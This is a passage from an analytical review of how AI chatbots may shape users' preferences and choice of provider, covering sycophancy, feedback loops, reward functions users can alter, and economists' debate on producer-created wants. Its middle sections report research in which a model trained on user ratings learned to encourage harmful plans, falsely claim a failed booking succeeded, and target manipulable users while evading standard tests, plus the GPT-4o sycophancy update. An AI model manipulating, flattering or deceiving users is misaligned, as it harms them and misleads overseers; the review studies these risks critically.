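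As Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, card records leave out free users and can't show why a customer left. Defaults probably matter most for free users, and someone who cancels a subscription may go on using the free version. Another set of bank data, from PNC, gives a different impression. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that these subscriptions were "getting stickier".

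Surveys suggest that people try several models but mostly settle on one. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users and found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% regularly used different ones for different tasks. *Beyond Benchmarks* found that 8.6% of ChatGPT's users had switched to it from another platform, compared with 31.1% of Claude's. Most people start with ChatGPT, much as they might start with a model preinstalled on their phone.

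Zou, who works at the company Profound, also found that people trust the assistants they use. Among people who used Claude, 76% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 41% of those who knew of it but didn't use it. Zou concludes that users come to trust Claude by using it, but they may equally have started using it because they already trusted it. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations, and in a feedback loop both would be true.

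An assistant's memory of a user could make leaving harder. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that people who have confided in one assistant for years will hesitate to start again with a new one, and that this will concentrate the market. The low retention of paying customers counts somewhat against this. Companies have also made switching easier. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* reports that Google introduced tools for importing memories and full chat histories into Gemini. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026), most major chatbots let users download their conversations, and Claude accepts a summary of what another assistant remembers.

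Memory also affects what chatbots tell the users who stay. Columbia Journalism Review describes a small study of 38 people in which researchers at MIT and Penn State found that memory made chatbots more sycophantic. The chatbots also echoed users' political views, for example when summarising the news.

*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) identifies a related risk, "relational schema lock-in", in which an assistant builds up a picture of a user and lets it override what she is asking for now. Suppose a woman has spent a year asking for gentle encouragement and now wants harsh criticism of her novel. If the assistant keeps encouraging her, her past choices are limiting her present one. Moving her saved memories to a rival assistant might not help, because the old picture of her would move with them.

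### From changed views to the next choice

The step from changed views to a changed choice of model is the least tested, though two studies come fairly close to testing it. In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group had no chatbot. At the end, the sycophantic group was nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions.

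Using the sycophantic chatbot therefore changed how people ranked their sources of advice. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations can't explain this, because the researchers reset the chat history after each one. But the change appeared early and persisted, whereas a strong feedback loop should have made it grow. People did feel increasingly understood over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one.

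In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants said whether they wanted emotional support from a human or an AI, and some then received the other. The AI's good ratings came mostly from people who had chosen it and got it. The AI was no more empathic with them than with people who hadn't chosen it, so choosing it seems to have improved their experience. Talking to the AI also shifted preferences among people who had not wanted it, much as the default did in the worked example.

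In both studies, however, the alternative to the AI was a person. Neither tested whether people who had used a model with one set of values would then choose it over a model with different values. Researchers have measured people's preference for agreeable models, the effect of conversations on their views, and how much more they trust models that agree with them. It is still conjecture that the changed views then determine which model people choose.

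A direct test would randomly assign people models with different leanings, wait several months, and then let everyone choose freely. If people tended to keep the model they had been given, habit alone could explain it, even if nobody's values had changed. Researchers would therefore also need to check whether the people whose views had changed the most were the most likely to keep their model.

### Feedback across a whole population

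The same kind of loop could involve millions of people at once, because companies train new models partly on what users say and prefer. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when people learn from an AI that is also learning from them. In their mathematical model, each user estimates an unknown quantity by repeatedly taking her own imperfect measurements and consulting an AI that combines the beliefs of all its users. She treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it includes her own earlier opinion.

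Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own. If

(*N* − 1) λ₁λ₂ > 1

everyone is certain to end up with a false belief. If the product is 1 or less, they converge on the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for the false belief to take hold. The reason is that everyone counts the same evidence again in each round, so confidence multiplies while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Small errors in the early measurements soon outweigh everything that comes later. Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust an AI less if it draws on a larger group, so a big population doesn't guarantee this outcome.

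Their model has only one AI, and competition would raise the threshold. If four providers each learned only from their own 25 users, both weights would have to exceed 0.2. If every user had a personal model that learned only from her, the product of the two weights would have to exceed 1, so at least one side would have to trust the other more than itself. Rival models would therefore offer some protection, as long as they didn't also learn from each other's output. But each group that passed the threshold could settle on a different false belief.

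To illustrate this with real opinions, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to simulate 100 people with views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an AI authority that could see and summarise everyone's views. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so the result shows that the loop can work in principle but provides little evidence of how strongly real people would respond.

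They also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. If models were reinforcing common ideas, the moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages should have become less varied. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of the three version changes they could examine. Among the most active 1% of users, variety appeared to fall after updates on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically reliable.

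The timing fits a feedback loop, but Qiu and colleagues say they don't yet know why variety fell, and they call the evidence early. The data record what people typed, not what they believed. Variety might have fallen because a new version attracted people with narrower tasks, or because existing users learned which requests it handled well.

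## Why training on user approval can reward changing the user

An AI model can learn to change its users even if the company training it doesn't intend that. Developers train a model by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the score depends on users' approval, a model can raise it by serving users better or by turning them into people who approve more readily, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model can score higher by changing the user in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

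In their terms, an objective creates an influence incentive if every best-scoring way of pursuing it moves the user's preferences away from their baseline, meaning the path those preferences would have taken without the AI system. A company can create such an incentive by accident, for example by rewarding a chatbot for telling entertaining stories when the most entertaining ones all make readers more gullible.

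### Rewards that the system can alter

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of possible world states, a set of actions, and a rule for how each action changes the state. A reward function gives the system points for each action, and the system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most points in total. The reward function never changes, and it plays the same role as the doctor's fixed utility function in Collina and colleagues' theory.

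Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, drops that assumption. It adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she would evaluate the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The same action can therefore earn different rewards depending on the person's cognitive state.

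Because θ combines beliefs and preferences, "influence" becomes a very broad term. If someone learns that ibuprofen would suit her better than aspirin, her θ changes, although she still wants the same thing. Carroll and colleagues agree that this shouldn't normally count as a change in what she wants. They combine beliefs and preferences because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate them.

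### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original self. The two versions of Bob score these actions very differently.

| Who is scoring | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
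| Conspiracy theorist Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose that at each step the system gets its points from whoever Bob is at that moment. The first push costs it 100 points, because original Bob hates it. But the second push goes to a conspiracy theorist, who gives it 100 points, and so does every push after that. Over *H* steps, the totals are

always showing conspiracy theories: −100 + 100(*H* − 1)

always doing nothing: 10*H*

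Over one step, doing nothing earns a total reward of 10, while influencing Bob earns −100. Over two steps, doing nothing still earns more, with 20 compared to 0. Over three steps, influencing Bob earns more, with 100 compared to 30, and over ten steps it earns 800 compared to 100.

Original Bob would rate three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 in total, but the system uses his rating only for the first step. A stronger objection from him would only delay the result. If he rated the first push at −1,000 instead of −100, influencing him would still produce a higher total score than leaving him alone from the thirteenth step onward.

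The claim that Bob is better off because he spends most of his time getting what he wants assumes that we can add up points from different versions of a person on one scale. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, and support their doubt with an example. A person starts out giving 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Once influenced, she gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both versions of her would rather be left alone, but the system still influences her at every step except the last, because the influenced version gives more points for everything. A chatbot trained on star ratings could similarly gain by making its users more generous raters, even if they never came to like what it did to them.

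### Why neither long nor short horizons are safe

Carroll and colleagues prove that Bob's case is not a freak. Their theorem covers settings with finitely many states and actions, no randomness and two versions of a person, where one particular action switches her permanently from the original version to the new one. If

long-run average score after the switch − best long-run average score without it > ε

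for some positive ε, then over a long enough horizon every policy with the highest total makes the switch. The horizon is the number of steps over which the system adds up its points. The cost of switching her is a fixed amount, while the gain grows with every step, so the gain eventually exceeds any cost.

People rarely change so permanently. In the persuasion experiments, most of the shift in opinion faded within a month. But training can reward a system for changing a user even when the change is temporary. Bob would go back to normal if the system stopped pushing him. It continues because each further push earns 100 points and keeps him from changing back.

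Making the system myopic, so that it considers only the next score, would protect original Bob but fails in other cases, such as clickbait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest headline earns a news site 5 points and a misleading one earns 8, but after being misled the reader gives only 1 point to anything the site shows her. A myopic system picks the misleading headline. Over three steps, however, starting with clickbait earns 10 points, while showing only honest headlines earns 15. A longer horizon helps here because losing the reader's trust lowers the system's later scores.

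YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues report that it worked. They also warn that a longer horizon could replace clickbait with addiction, which a system with a short horizon would never learn to create because it takes many steps. So lengthening or shortening the horizon can remove one kind of influence and introduce another.

### Which version of the person should judge

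If changing the horizon can't solve the problem, developers could change whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives using Bob and several other characters. Derek, whom they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work, badly wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one. Diana, tired and scrolling on her sofa, doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once it has, she is glad and wants more nudges.

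| Whose evaluation counts | Name of the objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current self, over many steps | Real-time reward | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Current self, one step at a time | Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Initial self | Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes poetry | Leaves her alone |
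| Final self | Final reward | Shows conspiracy theories | Pushes poetry until the last step | Nudges her |
| The self that would have existed without the AI | Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Current self, with all influence forbidden | Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| One self that the designer picks | Privileged reward | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
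| Every possible self | ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

If the user's initial self is the judge, the system gains nothing from the approval of someone it has changed, but it also ignores people who change their minds for good reasons. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the company learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to doubt. A therapy chatbot built this way could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that its client would otherwise have come to question. In Derek's case, serving his initial ambition turns him into someone who scores every further step at −10.

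Letting a person's final self judge the system is based on the idea that people see more clearly in hindsight. It also gives the system the most freedom to influence them, because it ignores their earlier objections. In Bob's case, the system scores higher by manipulating him, even in a single step. He gives it 100 points if it changes his preferences by showing him conspiracy theories, but 10 if it does nothing.

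Another approach is to score the system by the preferences the person would have had without it. She can then develop as she would have anyway, but the AI gets no credit for helping her improve on that path. The system can still influence people under this approach. Derek would keep his ambition if left to himself, so the system still pushes him into poetry. The constrained objective prevents this by forbidding any departure from the preferences the person would have had without the system, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system can then do nothing at all.

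A designer could instead pick one version of the person as the judge, perhaps a calm and fully informed one. This works if the designer picks well, but the mathematics doesn't determine which version to pick. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, though the system nudges her to exercise and exposes him to conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and get Diana to exercise, yet a formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases the same. Someone has to decide that the energetic version of Diana has an authority that the conspiracy theorist version of Bob lacks. Even Diana's case is arguable, since a tired adult may reasonably want her trainer to leave her alone.

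ParetoUD, short for Pareto unambiguous desirability, tries to avoid that decision by requiring that every version of the person the system could bring about consider the system's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the system must choose one that it couldn't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This can permit some influence, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career.

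Bob's two selves have no such common ground. Original Bob loses 110 points whenever the system shows him conspiracy theories instead of doing nothing, so he always vetoes it. Doing nothing always passes the test, because an option only has to be at least as good as doing nothing. The more someone's possible selves disagree, the fewer other options pass. Kanwal and Tran conclude that in real settings the rule would probably often result in inaction. A general-purpose chatbot can change people in so many ways that some possible version of a user would object to almost any answer on a contested subject. Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable and would instead limit how a system may change people.

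"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a service designed to respond. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Ratings and renewals come after the influence

Providers compete for ratings, renewals and hours of use, which all come from people who have already spent time with the model. These measures therefore reflect the judgement of the user's current or final self, and in Bob's case those selves rewarded the model for turning him into a conspiracy theorist. The doctor in Collina and colleagues' theory, by contrast, chose before talking to either chatbot.

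Carroll and colleagues show why a system that plans only one step ahead may still not be safe. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. A company with such a system deploys it, records how long people stay, retrains its predictions on the results and deploys it again. Each round of predictions reflects what the previous version went on to show people. Under ideal conditions, repeated rounds converge on the same behaviour as a system that plans the whole sequence in advance. Real services fall short of those conditions, since their predictions are imperfect and their users keep changing, but a system designed to plan one step ahead can still act as if it were planning further.

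The same reasoning plausibly applies to companies choosing between whole models. Suppose a provider gives two versions of its chatbot to different users, keeps the one with better retention after three months, and repeats this with every update. The provider is then selecting models by their effects over three months, even if it trained each version only on single replies. A version that taught people to want what it offers would do well in these tests, and the provider would see only that it was more popular.

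Competition lets users leave, a protection Bob lacks. If he could cancel his subscription after the first push, the system would end up with −100 points, and influencing him would not be rewarded. Flattery would still be rewarded, because many users like agreement from the start.

### What happened when language models trained on approval

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, paid annotators compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The annotators judge each reply after reading it, so Carroll and colleagues consider this closest to letting the final self judge. An annotator may prefer a reply because it is better, or because it flatters them or hides a mistake. But the annotators usually aren't the people who later use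 the chatbot, and the chatbot knows nothing about them individually. Both facts limit how much training can reward changing the user, and neither holds when the feedback comes from users themselves.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training could do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved well in most of their tests. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, in four kinds of conversation:

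- With users who wanted its blessing for drug use, theft or violence, the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, since users couldn't see the error and marked it down for admitting one.
- With users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In political conversations, it came to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

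Not every user is likely to reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that looked at average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour even when all users were manipulable, and when only 2% were, the model's scores were no different from the original model's.

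Neither remedy fully solved the problem. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations but improved the model's test scores, which could have given its developers false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better overall. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about the failed booking and instead learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

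These experiments are good evidence that models can learn to exploit flawed ratings, but much weaker evidence that they learn to change what people value. Most of the simulated users already wanted agreement or were deceived about a fact. Only the conversations about trying something harmful resemble Bob's case. In those, users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and then rated the chatbot more highly, a set-up Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. Training also covered only one or two turns of conversation. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not significantly increase. None of the users were real, though the paper cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct.

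### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a milder form of the problem appeared in a commercial product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter people, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

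Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This sounds a lot like the clickbait problem, in which a reply that pleases someone today may serve them badly over a month.

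This episode supports only limited conclusions. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Three or four days is also too short a time to show whether the update changed anyone's preferences. OpenAI reversed the update after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, so users' reactions helped expose a problem they had also helped cause. But this model was conspicuously sycophantic, and a subtler one might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

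*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for well-being, describes more troubling cases. In reported "delusional spirals", people told a chatbot they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, and it kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting ordinary explanations. The paper attributes this to training that rewards affirmation because affirmation scores well in short evaluations. The reports are consistent with that explanation, but they can't show that training caused the behaviour.

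### Whether approval is really the cause

Researchers still disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that sycophancy often increases after such training, and describes a mechanism by which flaws in human feedback teach a model to put agreement ahead of accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews more mixed evidence. One early study found sycophancy in models before any preference training, but a later attempt did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. Other researchers found that preference-training datasets reward protecting a user's self-image.

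The most direct test counts against the usual explanation, which attributes sycophancy to preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. It measured three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, echoing users' opinions, and flattering their self-image when giving advice. After each model had learned to imitate example answers, but before preference training, its sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

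The largest later increase came from rewarding the model OLMo 3 for answers a computer could check, not from training on approval. Its score on the opinion test rose from 79.6% to 81.8% with preference training, and then to 93.5% after this further stage.

This is strong evidence that approval isn't the only source of sycophancy, and probably not the main one in these models. It doesn't refute the argument about influence incentives, because these models learned from ready-made comparisons between replies, whereas Williams and colleagues' model trained repeatedly on feedback from the users it was talking to, and GPT-4o's update drew on ratings from ChatGPT's own users. Still, Yang and colleagues conclude that if a model picks up sycophancy mainly from the examples its developers select, the developers put it there and can't simply say they gave users what they asked for.

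A company could also make a model sycophantic by training it for some other quality that people like. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth had higher error rates than the originals, by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief. A provider that never trained on ratings, but made its models warmer after noticing that warmth kept more subscribers, could end up with much the same chatbot as one that did.

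## The economists' dispute over wants created by producers

Companies profited from changing what their customers wanted long before anyone trained AI models on users' approval. Since the 1950s, economists have argued about whether a producer deserves credit for satisfying a want it created. John Kenneth Galbraith thought it didn't. Friedrich Hayek replied that people learn nearly all their wants from others, and that this doesn't make those wants unimportant. Hayek was right about that, but a want that a company created is still poor evidence that its product was worth making.

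### Galbraith's dependence effect

Fellner and Spash quote Adam Smith's claim that "consumption is the sole end and purpose of all production". On this view, a society should make more goods because people want them. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) objected that this argument holds only if production doesn't create those wants. If making and selling goods also creates the desire for them, production "only fills a void that it has itself created", and satisfying the desire can't show that the goods were worth making.

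Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. The effort to find him these goods would deserve applause. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith compared economists who ignored producers' role in creating wants to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep them full.

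Production can create wants passively, as when one family's new car makes the neighbours want one, or actively, through advertising. In a later edition, Galbraith put American advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion, which he considered too much to leave out of a theory of demand. He also argued that a want can't be very urgent if a company has to create it, since nobody needs to tell a hungry man that he wants food.

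He accepted that a society could reasonably satisfy wants with bizarre, frivolous or even immoral origins, as long as the process of satisfying those wants didn't create them. He concluded only that economists can no longer assume that producing more makes people in a rich society better off, not that it makes the society worse off.

### Hayek's reply

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that people wouldn't want most goods if nobody produced them. He thought our innate wants were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he denied that this makes learned wants unimportant. Nobody wanted novels before there were any, and Hayek's taste for Jane Austen was not "original with" himself, in Galbraith's phrase. Schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature, and even employ writers to help. If Galbraith's argument worked, Hayek said, it would prove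 that literature and the other arts had little value.

Hayek also thought that Galbraith had exaggerated producers' power. In his view, Galbraith used phrases such as "the fruits of production" that implied producers determine what people want, without quite claiming it. Hayek argued that every producer tries to influence consumers, but its success also depends on its rivals and many other influences, and consumers can choose among the competing offers. Even if someone heard from only one producer, he expected the example of other consumers to influence them more. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could decide what consumers would want.

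### What survives of Galbraith's argument

Hayek's reply refutes the claim that created wants aren't urgent. Someone who has come to love novels would lose a great deal if she could no longer get them, whoever gave her the taste. Likewise, the man whose demons made him want a silk shirt really does want one, and it would be unkind to refuse him because of where the desire came from.

Hayek's reply doesn't defeat the claim about justification. Suppose publishers create the taste for novels and tobacco companies create the craving for cigarettes. Readers and smokers both want what they are buying, but most people still think literature has enriched readers' lives and tobacco hasn't enriched smokers' lives. They must be relying on something other than demand, such as what novels teach or what cigarettes do to the lungs. Hayek's example is persuasive because his readers already have other reasons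 to value literature.

A supporter of user choice can't easily use those reasons, because the proposal was meant to ensure that no one else had to decide which values are good. If a model has taught its users to want what it offers, its defenders can compare it to Jane Austen rather than tobacco, but justifying that comparison requires a standard other than what the users want.

There is good evidence for Hayek's view that no producer controls demand. In 1967 Galbraith argued that General Motors, which made about half of America's cars, could decide what shape people thought a car should be. The economist David Henderson notes in his Econlib biography of Galbraith that the company's market share had fallen by more than half by 2005. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) describes Jean-Jacques Lambin's study of 107 brands in western Europe. Lambin found that advertising raised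 a brand's sales, but only to a limited extent, and he thought that both critics and defenders of advertising had overstated its power.

But this evidence is about the choice between brands. General Motors lost customers to other car companies, all of which wanted people to drive. In *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, Steedman (2011) uses an older distinction between advertising one firm's product and promoting a whole industry's, as British hatmakers once did by advertising hats in general. Competition tends to cancel out the influence of rival brands but not an influence that all the rivals share, and the same applies to AI providers.

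Hayek's test, whether a producer can determine what people want, is also too strict. A company needs only enough influence to change the choice. In the earlier example, a small shift was enough to make the user prefer the model that came with her phone. Influence on this scale mainly affects people who were nearly indifferent, so it weakens the evidence from users' choices without making it worthless. Hayek also appealed to the example of other consumers, which can dilute a producer's influence but can also spread it, since, as he noted himself, the people a producer has persuaded become examples to everyone else.

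### One campaign judged by different tastes

According to Bagwell, economists before the 20th century paid little attention to advertising, partly because their theory assumed that consumers already knew every price and quality and that their preferences never changed. Such consumers would have no reason to respond to an advertisement. Later economists had to decide whether advertising changes people's tastes and, if so, which tastes should count.

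Only one company makes a scented candle, and each candle costs it £20 to produce. Leah would pay up to £40 for one and Tom up to £10. The company makes the most profit, £20, by charging £40 and selling only to Leah. It then spends £20 on a campaign, after which Leah would pay up to £60 and Tom up to £45. Now it makes the most profit by charging £45 and selling to both. It earns £50 before subtracting the cost of the campaign and £30 after, so the campaign raises its profit by £10.

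The total gain to everyone is what the candles are worth to the people who get them, minus the cost of the candles and the campaign. The price cancels out because the company receives what buyers pay.

| Which tastes count | Gain without the campaign | Gain with the campaign | Effect of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes before the campaign | £20 | −£10 | −£30 |
| Tastes after the campaign | £40 | £45 | +£5 |
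| Whatever tastes people have at the time | £20 | £45 | +£25 |

Judged by the old tastes, the campaign wastes £20 on advertising and £10 on making Tom a candle that costs £20 but is worth £10 to him. Judged by the new tastes, it produces a net gain of £5, because Tom values the candle at £45 and the candle and advertising together cost £40. The last row uses the old tastes if there is no campaign and the new tastes if there is, so it also includes the £20 increase in how much Leah values the candle she would have bought anyway.

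Avinash Dixit and Victor Norman (1978), whose analysis Bagwell sets out, insisted on using the same tastes to judge the situation with and without advertising. They allowed either the old or the new ones, and reached a surprising result. When a monopolist's advertising raises its price, the company advertises too much by either standard. For a small increase in advertising,

gain to society ≈ gain in profit − (rise in price × number already sold)

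Judged by the new tastes, the campaign is worth £10 to the company but only £5 to everyone together, because Leah pays £5 more for a candle she would have bought anyway. Her extra £5 adds to the company's profit but not to the total. If the campaign had cost £28, the company would still have gained £2, but society would have lost £3. So even someone who fully accepts the tastes that advertising produces can object to the amount of advertising.

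Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, challenged this result, pointing out that it can fail when there are several consumers, because the people who bought before the campaign may not be the ones who value the product most afterwards. Suppose the campaign had raised Tom's valuation to £60 and Leah's to £45. The company's price and profit would be the same, but the gain, measured by the new tastes, would be £20 instead of £5, because without the campaign the only candle would have gone to Leah, who values it less by those tastes. Bagwell adds that the evidence on whether advertising raises prices is mixed.

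Whether we judge a buyer's welfare by her old tastes or her new ones doesn't always matter. Steedman describes two traders with a fixed total stock of two goods. The seller uses up some of his own goods on promotion, gets better terms from the buyer, and ends up consuming more of both goods. The buyer must then have less of both, so she is worse off by either set of tastes.

### Keeping tastes fixed

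George Stigler and Gary Becker, of the University of Chicago, argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists need not say that advertising changes tastes. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are there every year and are the same for everyone.

On their theory, people don't want market goods for themselves. They use them to produce what they really want, such as prestige or a pleasant home, and advertising affects how much of it they expect to get from each purchase. In symbols,

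price of what the buyer really wants = price of the product / *g*

where *g* is how much of it she thinks one unit of the product provides. If a £100 necklace seems to provide 10 units of prestige, each unit costs her £10. If advertising convinces her that it provides 20, each costs £5 and she is more likely to buy, although she wants prestige no more than before.

But her belief may be false. Stigler and Becker say that advertising makes the household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the product. That is enough to explain what people buy, which was their aim, but not to show whether the advertising did any good. Suppose Leah and Tom always wanted a cosy home, and the campaign told them how much the candle would help. If the campaign was accurate, the candle was worth £60 and £45 to them all along, and the campaign did £5 of good. If it was false, the candle is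 still worth only £40 and £10, and the campaign did £30 of harm.

*A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (Becker and Murphy, 1993) also keeps tastes fixed, but treats advertisements as something people consume alongside the product. In Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes*, Kevin Murphy compares an advertisement and its product to films and popcorn, each of which makes people want the other. An advertisement is a good if people would pay to see it and a bad if someone would have to pay them to see it. If Leah and Tom enjoy a candle more when it has a glamorous image, the campaign does £25 of good, as in the last row of the table. Bagwell explains that a monopolist may advertise too little in such cases, because it can't charge buyers for all the extra enjoyment.

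An advertisement can also sell a product by making life without it worse. Quiggin (2006) points out in *Becker and Murphy on advertising* that making people discontented with what they already own works just as well. Suppose the campaign makes Leah and Tom ashamed of how their homes smell, so that going without a candle now feels £20 worse to her and £35 worse to him. They would pay the same £60 and £45 as before, but buying the candle would only leave them as well off as if they had bought it without the campaign. The campaign then does £30 of harm. The company's sales records would be the same if the campaign had delighted its customers instead.

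Becker and Murphy's test distinguishes these cases, because people would pay to see the glamorous campaign but would have to be paid to see the shaming one. Quiggin argues that most advertising fails this test, and Crooked Timber's *TANSTAAFL* (2015) notes that nobody willingly consumes ordinary advertisements unless they come with a programme or web page. Becker and Murphy largely agree about television, where they think programmes compensate viewers for advertisements that often cause anxiety, envy or guilt. Keeping tastes fixed is therefore not a defence of advertising. But as Bagwell observes, the test assumes that people choose whether to see an advertisement, which they don't when it is on a passing bus.

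### How far the comparison carries to AI models

An advertisement is separate from the product, so people can buy the candle without seeing the campaign, and economists can compare sales before and after it. But an AI model influences its users through the answers they came for. A person who has used one for a year has no separate record of what she would have wanted without it, so the first row of the table is harder to fill in for her than for Leah.

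Becker and Murphy's test is also harder to apply here, because nobody sells a chatbot's influence separately from its help. Researchers can approximate the test by comparing versions of a chatbot with and without a particular slant. By this measure, Velez and colleagues' covert arguments were a mild bad, since they made people slightly less willing to keep using the service. Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbot would probably pass, since people enjoyed it, but that doesn't show they would have approved beforehand of how it changed their views.

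People can usually recognise an advertisement and know that the company paid for it, so they can discount its claims. Most users of the biased writing assistants didn't notice the slant, and warnings didn't protect them.

Independent advice also helps to make advertising a more reliable sign of quality. Bagwell describes a study of 178 brands of running shoes, in which how much a brand advertised was more closely linked to the quality of its shoes after a magazine published ratings. A chatbot is often the adviser as well as the product. Someone might ask it which running shoes to buy, how to vote, and whether a rival chatbot would suit her better. She can still read reviews or ask the rival, but she has less reason to if she already trusts the chatbot's answer.

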